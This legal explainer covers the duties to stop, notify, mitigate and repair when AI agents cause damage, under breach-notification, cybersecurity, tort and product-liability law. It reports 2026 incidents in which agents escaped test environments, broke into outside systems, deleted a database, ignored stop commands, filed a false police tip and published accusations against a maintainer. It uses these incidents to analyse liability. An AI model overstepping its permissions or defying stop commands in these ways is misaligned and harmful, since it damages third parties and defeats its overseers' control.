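# Legal duties to mitigate and notify when AI agents cause damage

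## Who is involved when an AI agent causes damage, and what the law can ask of them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as web browsing, code or payments, without a person approving each step. When an agent causes damage, for example by deleting a company's database, leaking records or getting into a stranger's computer system, the law may require someone to stop it, notify those affected, limit further loss and remedy the harm. Legislatures wrote few of these duties with agents in mind. Most come from older law on data breaches, contracts, product recalls and torts (civil wrongs, which can arise even between strangers). Since 2025, the first AI incident reporting laws have added to these duties.

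### How an agent does damage

Someone gives the agent a goal. The model proposes a step towards it, such as a command to run or a web form to fill in. The software around the model carries out the step, using the agent's passwords and permissions, and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. This repeats until the model treats the goal as met or something stops it.

AI agents and payroll scripts both run without anyone's approval, but a programmer wrote every step of the payroll script and could list in advance what it will do. Nobody can write that list for an agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the EU's data protection supervisor that is based on this difference: agents pursue "goals rather than isolated tasks". *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) instead defines agents by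 the lack of human approval for each action. The two tests identify much the same software, and the second is probably easier to use in court, where lawyers can establish who approved what.

An AI agent can cause damage very quickly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 695 failures from two public incident databases. In 242 of them, the agent led the work while people only delegated, approved or watched. (The databases mostly contain incidents the press reported, so these numbers can't be used to estimate a failure rate.) In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A duty to intervene is no use when the damage happens that quickly, but limiting the agent's permissions in advance or keeping a backup out of its reach can help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,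 2026) likewise warns that autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Even a person who is watching may not be able to stop the agent. In another of the 695 failures, a user sent repeated stop commands while an agent mass-deleted a Gmail inbox, but the agent kept deleting.

An agent with a browser and some passwords can also cause damage in systems its operator does not own. Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An agent can harm someone without breaking into a system. Wang and colleagues report that after the volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's contribution, the agent searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. He had not agreed to any terms of service and had no account that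 could be closed.

Damage can also go unnoticed. An agent from Lovable, a company whose product builds apps, wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault shipped in more than 170 apps. A legal deadline that runs from discovery starts late in such cases, and the evidence may be gone by then. The EU's main AI statute, the AI Act, requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that a slow security compromise can last longer than that. They also concede that none of these traits is strictly unique to agents, though agents have more of them.

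### The people in the chain

In a hypothetical case, a company called Corvid builds an AI model and an agent that runs on it. Hallam Freight, a haulage firm, subscribes to the agent and connects it to the firm's email and scheduling systems. One Friday evening Dana, a dispatcher at Hallam, asks the agent to remove duplicate bookings from next week's schedule, then goes home.

Some of those bookings also appear in the online system of Tarn Cold Storage, a warehouse that has no contract with Hallam or Corvid. The agent finds a Tarn password in an old email from a customer the two firms share, logs in, and deletes live bookings that look like duplicates. It also saves a copy of Tarn's customer list at a web address anyone can open. Nobody notices until Monday, when drivers with refrigerated loads arrive at Tarn and find no space, and some of the food spoils.

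Corvid is the developer, the company that builds the model or agent. EU law calls it the provider, a term that the AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, extend to a company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. Hallam is the deployer, the business or body that uses an agent under its own authority. Dana is the user, the person who gives the agent a task. If she had used it at home to sort her holiday photographs, there would be no deployer under EU law, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Tarn and the people on its customer list are affected third parties, meaning they suffer harm from an agent without having a contract with the companies behind it.

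Real chains are often longer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement of how English private law treats AI harm. Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group, summarises the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* and lists the participants as data providers, developers of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which others build), application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. Chains can also be shorter, because a developer that tests its own agent is also its deployer, as in some of the 2026 incidents.

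Some of these parties have contracts with each other. The subscription agreement between Corvid and Hallam may settle which of them pays for what. But as the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out, such terms do not bind consumers or regulators. They do not bind Tarn either, so Tarn has to base its claim on tort law or a statute.

### Why the agent itself owes nothing

Software has no legal personality. It cannot own money, pay a fine or appear in court, so every duty has to fall on a person or a company. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce began from that premise and concluded that English law can generally be applied to AI harms without a special liability regime.

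An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongs at work even when the employer did nothing wrong itself, a rule called vicarious liability. Whittaker explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, since the system is not a person who can commit a wrong. So if Dana used the agent carelessly, Hallam is liable for Dana's carelessness. If Dana behaved sensibly, Tarn must look for a failing by Hallam or Corvid itself, such as giving the agent unrestricted access to an inbox with passwords in it.

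The word "agent" adds to the confusion because in law it means someone who consents to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. Frankfurt Kurnit expects American courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the software authorised what it did. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday itself could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen job applicants.

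Defendants have tried to blame the software. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline liable for what the chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. In California, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (as published by Public.Law), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault.

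### Four duties that ordinary speech runs together

When people say that a company must "mitigate" an incident, they may mean any of four things, and the law treats them separately.

Whoever controls the agent at the time usually has the duty to stop it. This is the deployer, or the developer if it can cut off access remotely. In private law this duty comes mainly from tort. In the invented case, it means revoking the agent's access on Friday night, if anyone at Hallam or Corvid knew about the problem.

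Duties to notify come mostly from statute. Breach notification laws generally place the duty on the organisation that holds the data or runs the affected system, while the newer AI incident laws place it mainly on developers. Tarn held the customer list, so it may have to write to its customers about the break-in even though it was the victim.

Two rules about limiting the loss apply to different parties. The party that caused a danger may have to reduce its effects, for instance by telling Tarn which bookings have gone while there is still time to restore them. Where that obligation exists, it comes from tort or contract. The injured party is subject to what lawyers call a duty to mitigate, a rule from the law of damages under which Tarn cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. Despite its name, this rule is not a duty owed to anyone, so nobody can sue Tarn for breaking it.

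Repair also has two parts. Whoever is liable in tort or contract must restore the bookings or pay for their loss. The developer is mainly responsible for correcting the agent so that it does not cause the same damage at another warehouse, under product safety law, the AI Act or the terms of sale. Recall is part of this second duty. Recalling software rarely involves returning anything, and the AI Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have.

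### Negligence, strict liability and sharing the bill

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. California's general rule, as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, makes people responsible for injury caused by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.

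The main dispute about agents is over foreseeability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out the argument for the defence, which is that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and its user cannot foresee them all. Blycha and colleagues answer that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. On their view, published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have already put deployers on notice, and unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. Their position looks stronger, at least for businesses in England, because the taskforce used the same test. It thought it highly likely that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Dana could not have predicted the password in the email, but could probably have foreseen that an agent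 with broad access might delete the wrong records.

The taskforce thought the developer of a general-purpose model was unlikely, in most circumstances, to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, but that the developer of a narrowly targeted application was much more exposed. Corvid makes both the model and the agent, so its liability would depend heavily on what it sold the agent for. The law firm Pinsent Masons infers from the statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating that way. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when an agent hands work to sub-agents the user cannot see, the user's failure to step in should not relieve the developer of responsibility.

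Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, as published by the Council of the EU, treats software as a product and requires the claimant to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It would not help Tarn, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A private individual whose family photographs were destroyed by an agent would be much better placed. In England, strict product liability probably does not cover pure software, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to goods, though the Law Commission is reviewing this. American product liability law also developed around physical things, and how it applies to agents remains unsettled.

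Where several parties are liable for the same damage, joint and several liability lets the claimant collect the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose Tarn loses £100,000, a court puts 70% of the fault on Hallam and 30% on Corvid, and Hallam is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, Tarn can recover the full £100,000 from Corvid, which is left with a worthless claim against Hallam for £70,000. If each party is liable only for its own share, Tarn gets only £30,000. The directive requires joint and several liability, but only among the businesses it makes liable, chiefly manufacturers, component makers and importers. It does not make a deployer liable if the deployer merely uses an agent.

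### Duties to the state and duties to the injured

All of this liability is private, which means the injured party sues and the remedy is usually damages. A regulatory duty is owed to the state, and a public authority enforces it with orders or penalties. The AI Act's duties are almost all regulatory. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's observation that the Act contains extensive regulatory measures but does not address private law liability. Filing a report that Corvid owes a regulator does not compensate Tarn, and Corvid still owes the report even if it pays Tarn in full.

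The state can also sue. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Blycha and colleagues describe the suit as alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

A breach of a regulatory duty can still help a private claimant. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption, but it bears the burden of doing so.

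## What happened in the 2026 agent incidents, from damage to notice

A company cannot stop an agent, warn anyone or repair anything until it knows that something has gone wrong, and in several 2026 incidents finding out took weeks. Four dates matter in each incident: when the agent did the damage, when the company responsible for the agent found out, when the affected party heard about it, and when repair began. The time to detect runs from the damage to the company's discovery, and the time to notify runs from that discovery to the first message to the affected party.

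Detection is slow when nobody is watching the agent or when the person on duty doesn't take an alert seriously. Notification is slow because people who already know about the damage decide to wait. A legal deadline that runs from discovery therefore only pushes companies to notify faster, and it may even give them a reason not to look hard for damage.

### The Medicare statistics portal

An Australian case is the best documented because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them.

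In June, OpenAI asked an agent running on an unreleased model to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it broke into the site and retrieved public and non-public files.

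The harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, that the agent had read parts of some internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept any means of getting back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, but that the government was still investigating the files the agent had written to the server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

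Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the break-in at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had written it up by 12 August, 54 days after the damage. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It may have found the break-in slightly before 12 August, which would make the time to detection shorter and the time to notification longer, but the total from damage to notice would still be 83 days.

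The notice was an email, sent at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September to an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's cybersecurity team found it during a daily check of the inbox at 2.12pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The agency was responsible for the delay after that. Its staff began reviewing the report on Friday afternoon and started testing the claim on Monday 14 September, when work to secure the site was also under way. On Tuesday they confirmed the flaw, and the agency reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The minister responsible for Services Australia found out at the end of that week. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email.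 Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, 97 days after the break-in.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, and the report took another nine days to pass through the Australian government to the Prime Minister's office, 92 days in all. When a journalist asked Albanese how long the email had sat in the public mailbox, he began his answer with 15 September, the day the agency passed the report on. Documents released in November showed what had happened before then.

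#### Whether the mailbox or the delay mattered more

Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long to inform the Government" and then wrote to "just the public mailbox".

The four-week wait at OpenAI did more harm than the choice of mailbox. Because of that choice, the message went unread for a day and a half. It probably also seemed less urgent, since a report in an inbox for public tip-offs does not look like news that a foreign company's software has broken into a government server. If OpenAI had also written to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 10 September, the centre would have known five days sooner.

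The wait also left the site exposed. The flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used it while looking up medical spending. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI had a written record of the break-in and the agency did not know about it. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it, perhaps maliciously.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). That argument is weak in this case. A rough warning in August would have been enough, because Services Australia was better placed than OpenAI to check its own server, and it confirmed the flaw within two working days of starting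 to test for it. Waiting has some merit in general, since an early warning may be wrong and people soon ignore a company that sends many false alarms.

Kwon conceded as much, saying the lesson was that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed with a suggestion that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. That counts in OpenAI's favour, since it reported something it could probably have kept to itself. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, a security researcher, who thought the most important fact about the case was how long both OpenAI and the Australian government had taken to detect it.

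#### The apology and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI apologised on 28 September, US time, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better, and it called the event "a new kind of cyber incident". According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the post also said that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. Albanese had softened by then, and told reporters that OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public.

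Medicare was one of several sites involved. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four bodies whose websites or systems OpenAI connected with the activity: Services Australia, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. By the time of the hearing, the count had risen to at least five federal and state websites.

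At the hearing Kwon apologised again, in person, and said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The company would also monitor its agents more closely while training new models, and it was reviewing agent activity as far back as November 2025 for other break-ins. The promise of immediate notice addresses the 29-day delay between detection and notice. The 54-day delay before detection, which closer monitoring is meant to reduce, is harder to eliminate because OpenAI has to recognise an intrusion among billions of runs.

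An OpenAI spokesperson told Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, that the company was giving the affected organisations technical information to support their investigations and help them fix possible flaws. At Services Australia, the agency's own staff did the repair work.

### Hugging Face and the German wiki

OpenAI was searching its old records because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face is an American company that hosts a large public library of AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment with limited internet access, and they got out of it. DW quotes OpenAI as calling the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

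Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did. The break-in went on for days, and OpenAI did not notice it until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The headline puts the delay at a week. OpenAI publicly claimed responsibility on 21 July. By then Hugging Face already knew it had had an intruder, but OpenAI could still tell it whose agent was responsible and what else the agent had done.

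OpenAI had earlier chances to step in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report the company published in August. In late May, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents under test. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face followed some weeks later.

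The monitoring produced an alert and people reviewed it, but they misjudged what they saw. This makes it hard to fix a detection date, because a company can have the evidence for weeks before anyone there understands it. A lawyer for an injured party would argue that OpenAI's knowledge dated from 27 June. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though only "with the benefit of hindsight". The hindsight argument has some merit, because a company testing hacking skills presumably sees suspicious activity all the time. It is weaker for the agents' access to the internet, which the rules of the test forbade and which a team had seen a month before the alert.

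According to the same technical report, the agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account on another service, which the report does not name. A single escape can therefore affect several parties, each with its own date of notice. Some may be customers of customers, whom the developer cannot easily contact.

In another case earlier in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to a September article in Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents' activity on the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not rule out pressure from others. If the employees are right, OpenAI took an unremarkable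 amount of time to detect the activity but showed no sign of disclosing it until Reuters reported it.

### The false tip and the deleted database

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Usually, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The incidents include 20 visa applications and a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

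In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect the submission and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic considered the impact of all these incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

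The agent put a false statement into a murder inquiry, which could have sent detectives after the wrong person, though no data leaked and no system broke. The police could not easily have worked out what had happened. Security teams know how to look for traces of a break-in, but a false tip from an AI agent looks much like one from a person. Only Anthropic could say where the tip came from, so early notice was very useful to the police, even though the remedy was as simple as deleting a message.

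Three days before that report, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that his company would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner", as Pearlman reports. He also said that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Such a promise covers only the time between discovering a breach and reporting it, so a developer could keep it and still notify the affected party two months late if it took two months to discover the damage.

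All of these incidents happened while developers were testing or using their own agents. In the nine-second database deletion that Wang and colleagues recorded, the coding agent was working for PocketOS, a paying customer that also owned the data, so the deployer and the injured party were the same firm. Nobody outside the firm had to find it and tell it that its data was gone. The agent had deleted the backups it could reach, but the cloud provider held others, and these saved the database.

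Repair depended on a copy made before the incident and on a company that had neither built nor deployed the agent. Faster notice would not have saved anything. In the Medicare case, there was little to restore, but earlier notice would have closed the flaw weeks sooner.

### How much damage goes unnoticed

| Incident | Damage | Detection | Notice to the affected party | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
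| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Email on 10 September, read on 11 September | Under way on 14 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July, over several days | About a week late, according to people familiar with the investigation | OpenAI claimed responsibility publicly on 21 July | Others contained the break-in before OpenAI noticed |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Within about two months | About two months after the tip | Tip marked as spam |
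| PocketOS database (coding agent) | In about nine seconds | By PocketOS itself | Not needed, since the deployer owned the data | From the cloud provider's backups |

This table includes only incidents that somebody discovered, so it is not a reliable guide to the typical delay. The time to detect an undiscovered incident is still growing. The average delay among known incidents is therefore likely to be shorter than the average among all incidents, possibly by a lot. Severity is likely to be underestimated too. OpenAI's statement that its agent touched no patient records rests on OpenAI's review of its own logs, which is one reason why the Australian government began a forensic investigation.

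The known cases give a minimum for the number of incidents. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended, according to Information Age. To find these incidents, the company's models were searching about 50 petabytes of data on roughly 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day. Hardly any deployer could pay for that. If agents working for ordinary businesses stray into other people's systems at a similar rate, most of those businesses have no comparable way of finding out.

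OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it searched its records after the break-in at Hugging Face came to light, and that search had little to do with routine oversight. If the agents in July had picked a less watchful target, Services Australia might never have heard about the Medicare break-in. An outsider also cannot tell whether a developer that reports no incidents has well-behaved agents or searched less thoroughly.

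Comparing two independently compiled lists can give an estimate of how many organisations' systems the agents entered. Suppose developers find 100 such organisations in their own reviews. Independent auditors then check the server logs of a random sample of organisations and find 40 that the agents entered, only 20 of which the developers had found. The developers had found half of the auditors' cases, so their 100 are probably about half of the true total, which would be near 200. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked ones in the next catch.

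The method assumes that an incident missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. This is doubtful for agents, because both searches would find noisy break-ins like the one at Hugging Face and miss quiet ones, so the estimate would be too low. It would also leave out false tips, because a server log records that somebody submitted a form, but not whether the contents were true.

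## Data breach and cyber incident notification

OpenAI had a written record of the Medicare break-in for 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and general breach notification law probably let it wait. That law puts the duty to notify mainly on whoever holds the data or runs the system. Here that was Services Australia, which could not report a break-in it did not know about. The law works fairly well when an agent damages its own deployer's data, but badly when the agent gets into someone else's system.

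### Personal data in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an unusually broad definition of the breaches that can require notification. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. Because the definition includes accidents, there is no need to determine whether an agent leaked a file intentionally.

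Duties under the GDPR depend on an organisation's role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor, such as a cloud host, handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, but the regulation sets no limit in hours. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them without undue delay too. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU.

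Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) sets out the exceptions to Article 34. A controller does not have to notify individuals if encryption made the data unreadable, or if the controller has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead. The controller must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report.

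The notice to the regulator describes the breach, the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and the controller's response. A controller that does not know all this yet can send the information in stages. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it waited to understand more of the facts, which would therefore be a poor excuse under Article 33. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adds that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

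The agent itself has no role under the GDPR. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, treats an agent as a means that a controller chooses, much like any other software. A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is the deployer's processor when it handles personal data for the deployer's purposes. In the invented case from the opening section, Corvid, the developer, would owe its notice to Hallam Freight, the deployer, which would then owe any notices to the regulator and the people affected. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Privacy, also reads the guidance to mean that an agent's autonomy does not change who is responsible for the processing.

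The law firm Bristows is less sure. If an agent decides for itself which data to use and how, it is hard to say that the deployer made that decision. The developer is also often better placed to help, because it can change the product for every customer at once. Bristows suggests treating developers and deployers as joint controllers, though it jokes that this avoids answering the question. The Spanish answer looks better for ordinary business agents, because joint controllers still have to agree which of them will notify, and a deployer that has just discovered a leak needs to know who will do so without consulting a lawyer.

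### American law

All 50 US states have breach notification laws, but there is no comprehensive federal one (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). California's Civil Code section 1798.82 is a typical example with a fairly strict deadline. It applies when an unauthorised person acquires certain kinds of computerised personal information, such as a name together with a social security number or medical details. Since January 2026, a business that owns the data has had to notify affected Californians within 30 calendar days of discovering the breach. A business that maintains the data for someone else must notify the owner immediately.

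A file of names and delivery addresses is personal data under the GDPR, but losing it would not trigger the Californian law, which covers only listed types of data.

California also exempts good-faith acquisition by an employee or "agent" of the business for the business's own purposes, provided the information is not disclosed further. A deployer whose AI agent read files it should not have opened might try to rely on this exemption. The wording weighs against that argument, because software is not an agent in the legal sense. Applying the exemption would do little harm, though, since customers gain little from a warning about data that never left the company.

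Under the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), healthcare providers and insurers must tell patients about a breach of their health information without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it. If the breach affects 500 or more people, they must also tell the federal health department within the same period. Contractors have up to 60 days to tell the provider or insurer they work for.

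Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules also require companies listed on American stock markets to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and the company must decide whether it is without unreasonable delay. Because the rule is meant to protect shareholders, a very large company could expose thousands of people's records without having to file a disclosure with the SEC.

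### Cybersecurity law and the Australian scheme

Two EU laws apply even when no personal data is involved. The NIS2 directive covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, healthcare and cloud computing. Article 23 requires these organisations to send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

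Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements, which include software, to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. They must report on a similar timetable of 24 and 72 hours, and must also inform affected users. An agent that customers install on their own computers is a product under the Act. One that runs entirely as an online service mostly falls outside it, though NIS2 may cover the company behind the service.

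The Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission. If a criminal hides an instruction in a web page, and Corvid's installed agent reads it and sends the criminal a customer list, Corvid would have to report the weakness in its agent. Now suppose that nobody attacks the agent, but while tidying up bookings it breaks into a stranger's server through a flaw in the server's software. It is doubtful whether the maker of that software would have to report the flaw, because the agent is unlikely to count as a malicious actor. A sensible manufacturer would report it anyway, since criminals could find it too.

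Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme, part of the Privacy Act, covers federal agencies and most businesses with annual turnover above A$3 million. An organisation that is aware of reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach must take all reasonable steps to assess it within 30 days. If it has reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred and is likely to cause serious harm, it must tell the regulator and the people at risk as soon as practicable. If the agent in the Medicare case accessed no personal information, as the government believes, the scheme did not require even Services Australia to notify anyone.

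The following deadlines assume that the clock starts on Monday 1 February 2027 at 09:00.

| Rule | Who notifies whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller to regulator | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller to affected people | High risk to them | Without undue delay |
| California | Business that owns the data to affected residents | Unauthorised acquisition of listed data types | Wednesday 3 March |
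| HIPAA | Healthcare provider or insurer to patients | Breach of health information | Friday 2 April at the latest |
| SEC | Listed company to investors | Finding that an incident is material | Friday 5 February, if the finding is made on the Monday |
| NIS2 | Covered organisation to national authorities | Significant incident | Tuesday 2 February, 09:00 (warning); Thursday 4 February, 09:00 (report) |
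| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to national response team and EU cybersecurity agency | Severe incident or actively exploited vulnerability | Tuesday 2 February, 09:00 (warning); Thursday 4 February, 09:00 (report) |
| Australia | Organisation to regulator and people at risk | Likely serious harm | Assessment by Wednesday 3 March, then notice as soon as practicable |

The EU's general rule for counting periods leaves out the hour in which the event happens, and weekends count towards the 72 hours. A company that becomes aware of an incident between 9:00 and 10:00 on a Friday therefore arguably has until 10:00 on Monday to notify, though it would be unwise to rely on the extra time.

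### Pending changes in Brussels and Washington

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Controllers would have to notify the regulator of a breach only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so, according to LexBlog (2025). McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* points out that this risk threshold would match the existing one for telling individuals. Under the proposal, a sufficiently detailed incident report under the Cyber Resilience Act would also satisfy NIS2.

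These changes are not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It supports a 96-hour deadline and would also revise which breaches controllers must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council wants national reporting portals instead of the single EU portal the Commission proposed. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before negotiations could begin. The deadline remains 72 hours until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

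The extra day would make little difference, but the higher threshold could matter for agents. The EU's data protection authorities support both changes, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, and they have reason to want fewer trivial reports. But a minor leak by an agent may come from a fault that hundreds of other deployers share, like the flawed access check in Lovable's apps. A regulator that receives ten similar reports can see a pattern that a deployer with one small leak would miss, though under the higher threshold it might receive none of them.

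A pending rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require American companies that run critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its statutory deadline for the rule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that the agency sent the final rule there on 1 October. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), so reporting under CIRCIA remains voluntary for now.

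### When the clock starts

Under the European Data Protection Board's test, a controller becomes aware of a breach when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. If it only suspects a breach, it may investigate for a short time before the notification period starts, but it must begin the investigation promptly.

Under the test, a controller can be aware of a breach before it knows how bad the breach is. One of the Board's examples is a lost USB stick holding unencrypted personal data. The controller is aware as soon as it realises the stick is missing, even if it may never find out whether anyone read the files. If an outsider sends clear evidence of a leak, the controller is undoubtedly aware. Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* warns that companies probably cannot gain time by finishing a full risk assessment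 first.

When an AI agent leaks personal data, the notification deadline depends largely on who reads the agent's logs. Suppose Corvid, as Hallam's processor, notices a leak at 09:00 on Monday and tells Hallam at 17:00 on Tuesday. The Board considers a controller to be aware, in principle, once its processor has informed it. Hallam's 72 hours therefore end at 17:00 on Friday, 104 hours after Corvid noticed the leak. Each additional company between the model and the deployer can add delay because the GDPR sets no fixed deadline for processors, though deployers can write one into their contracts.

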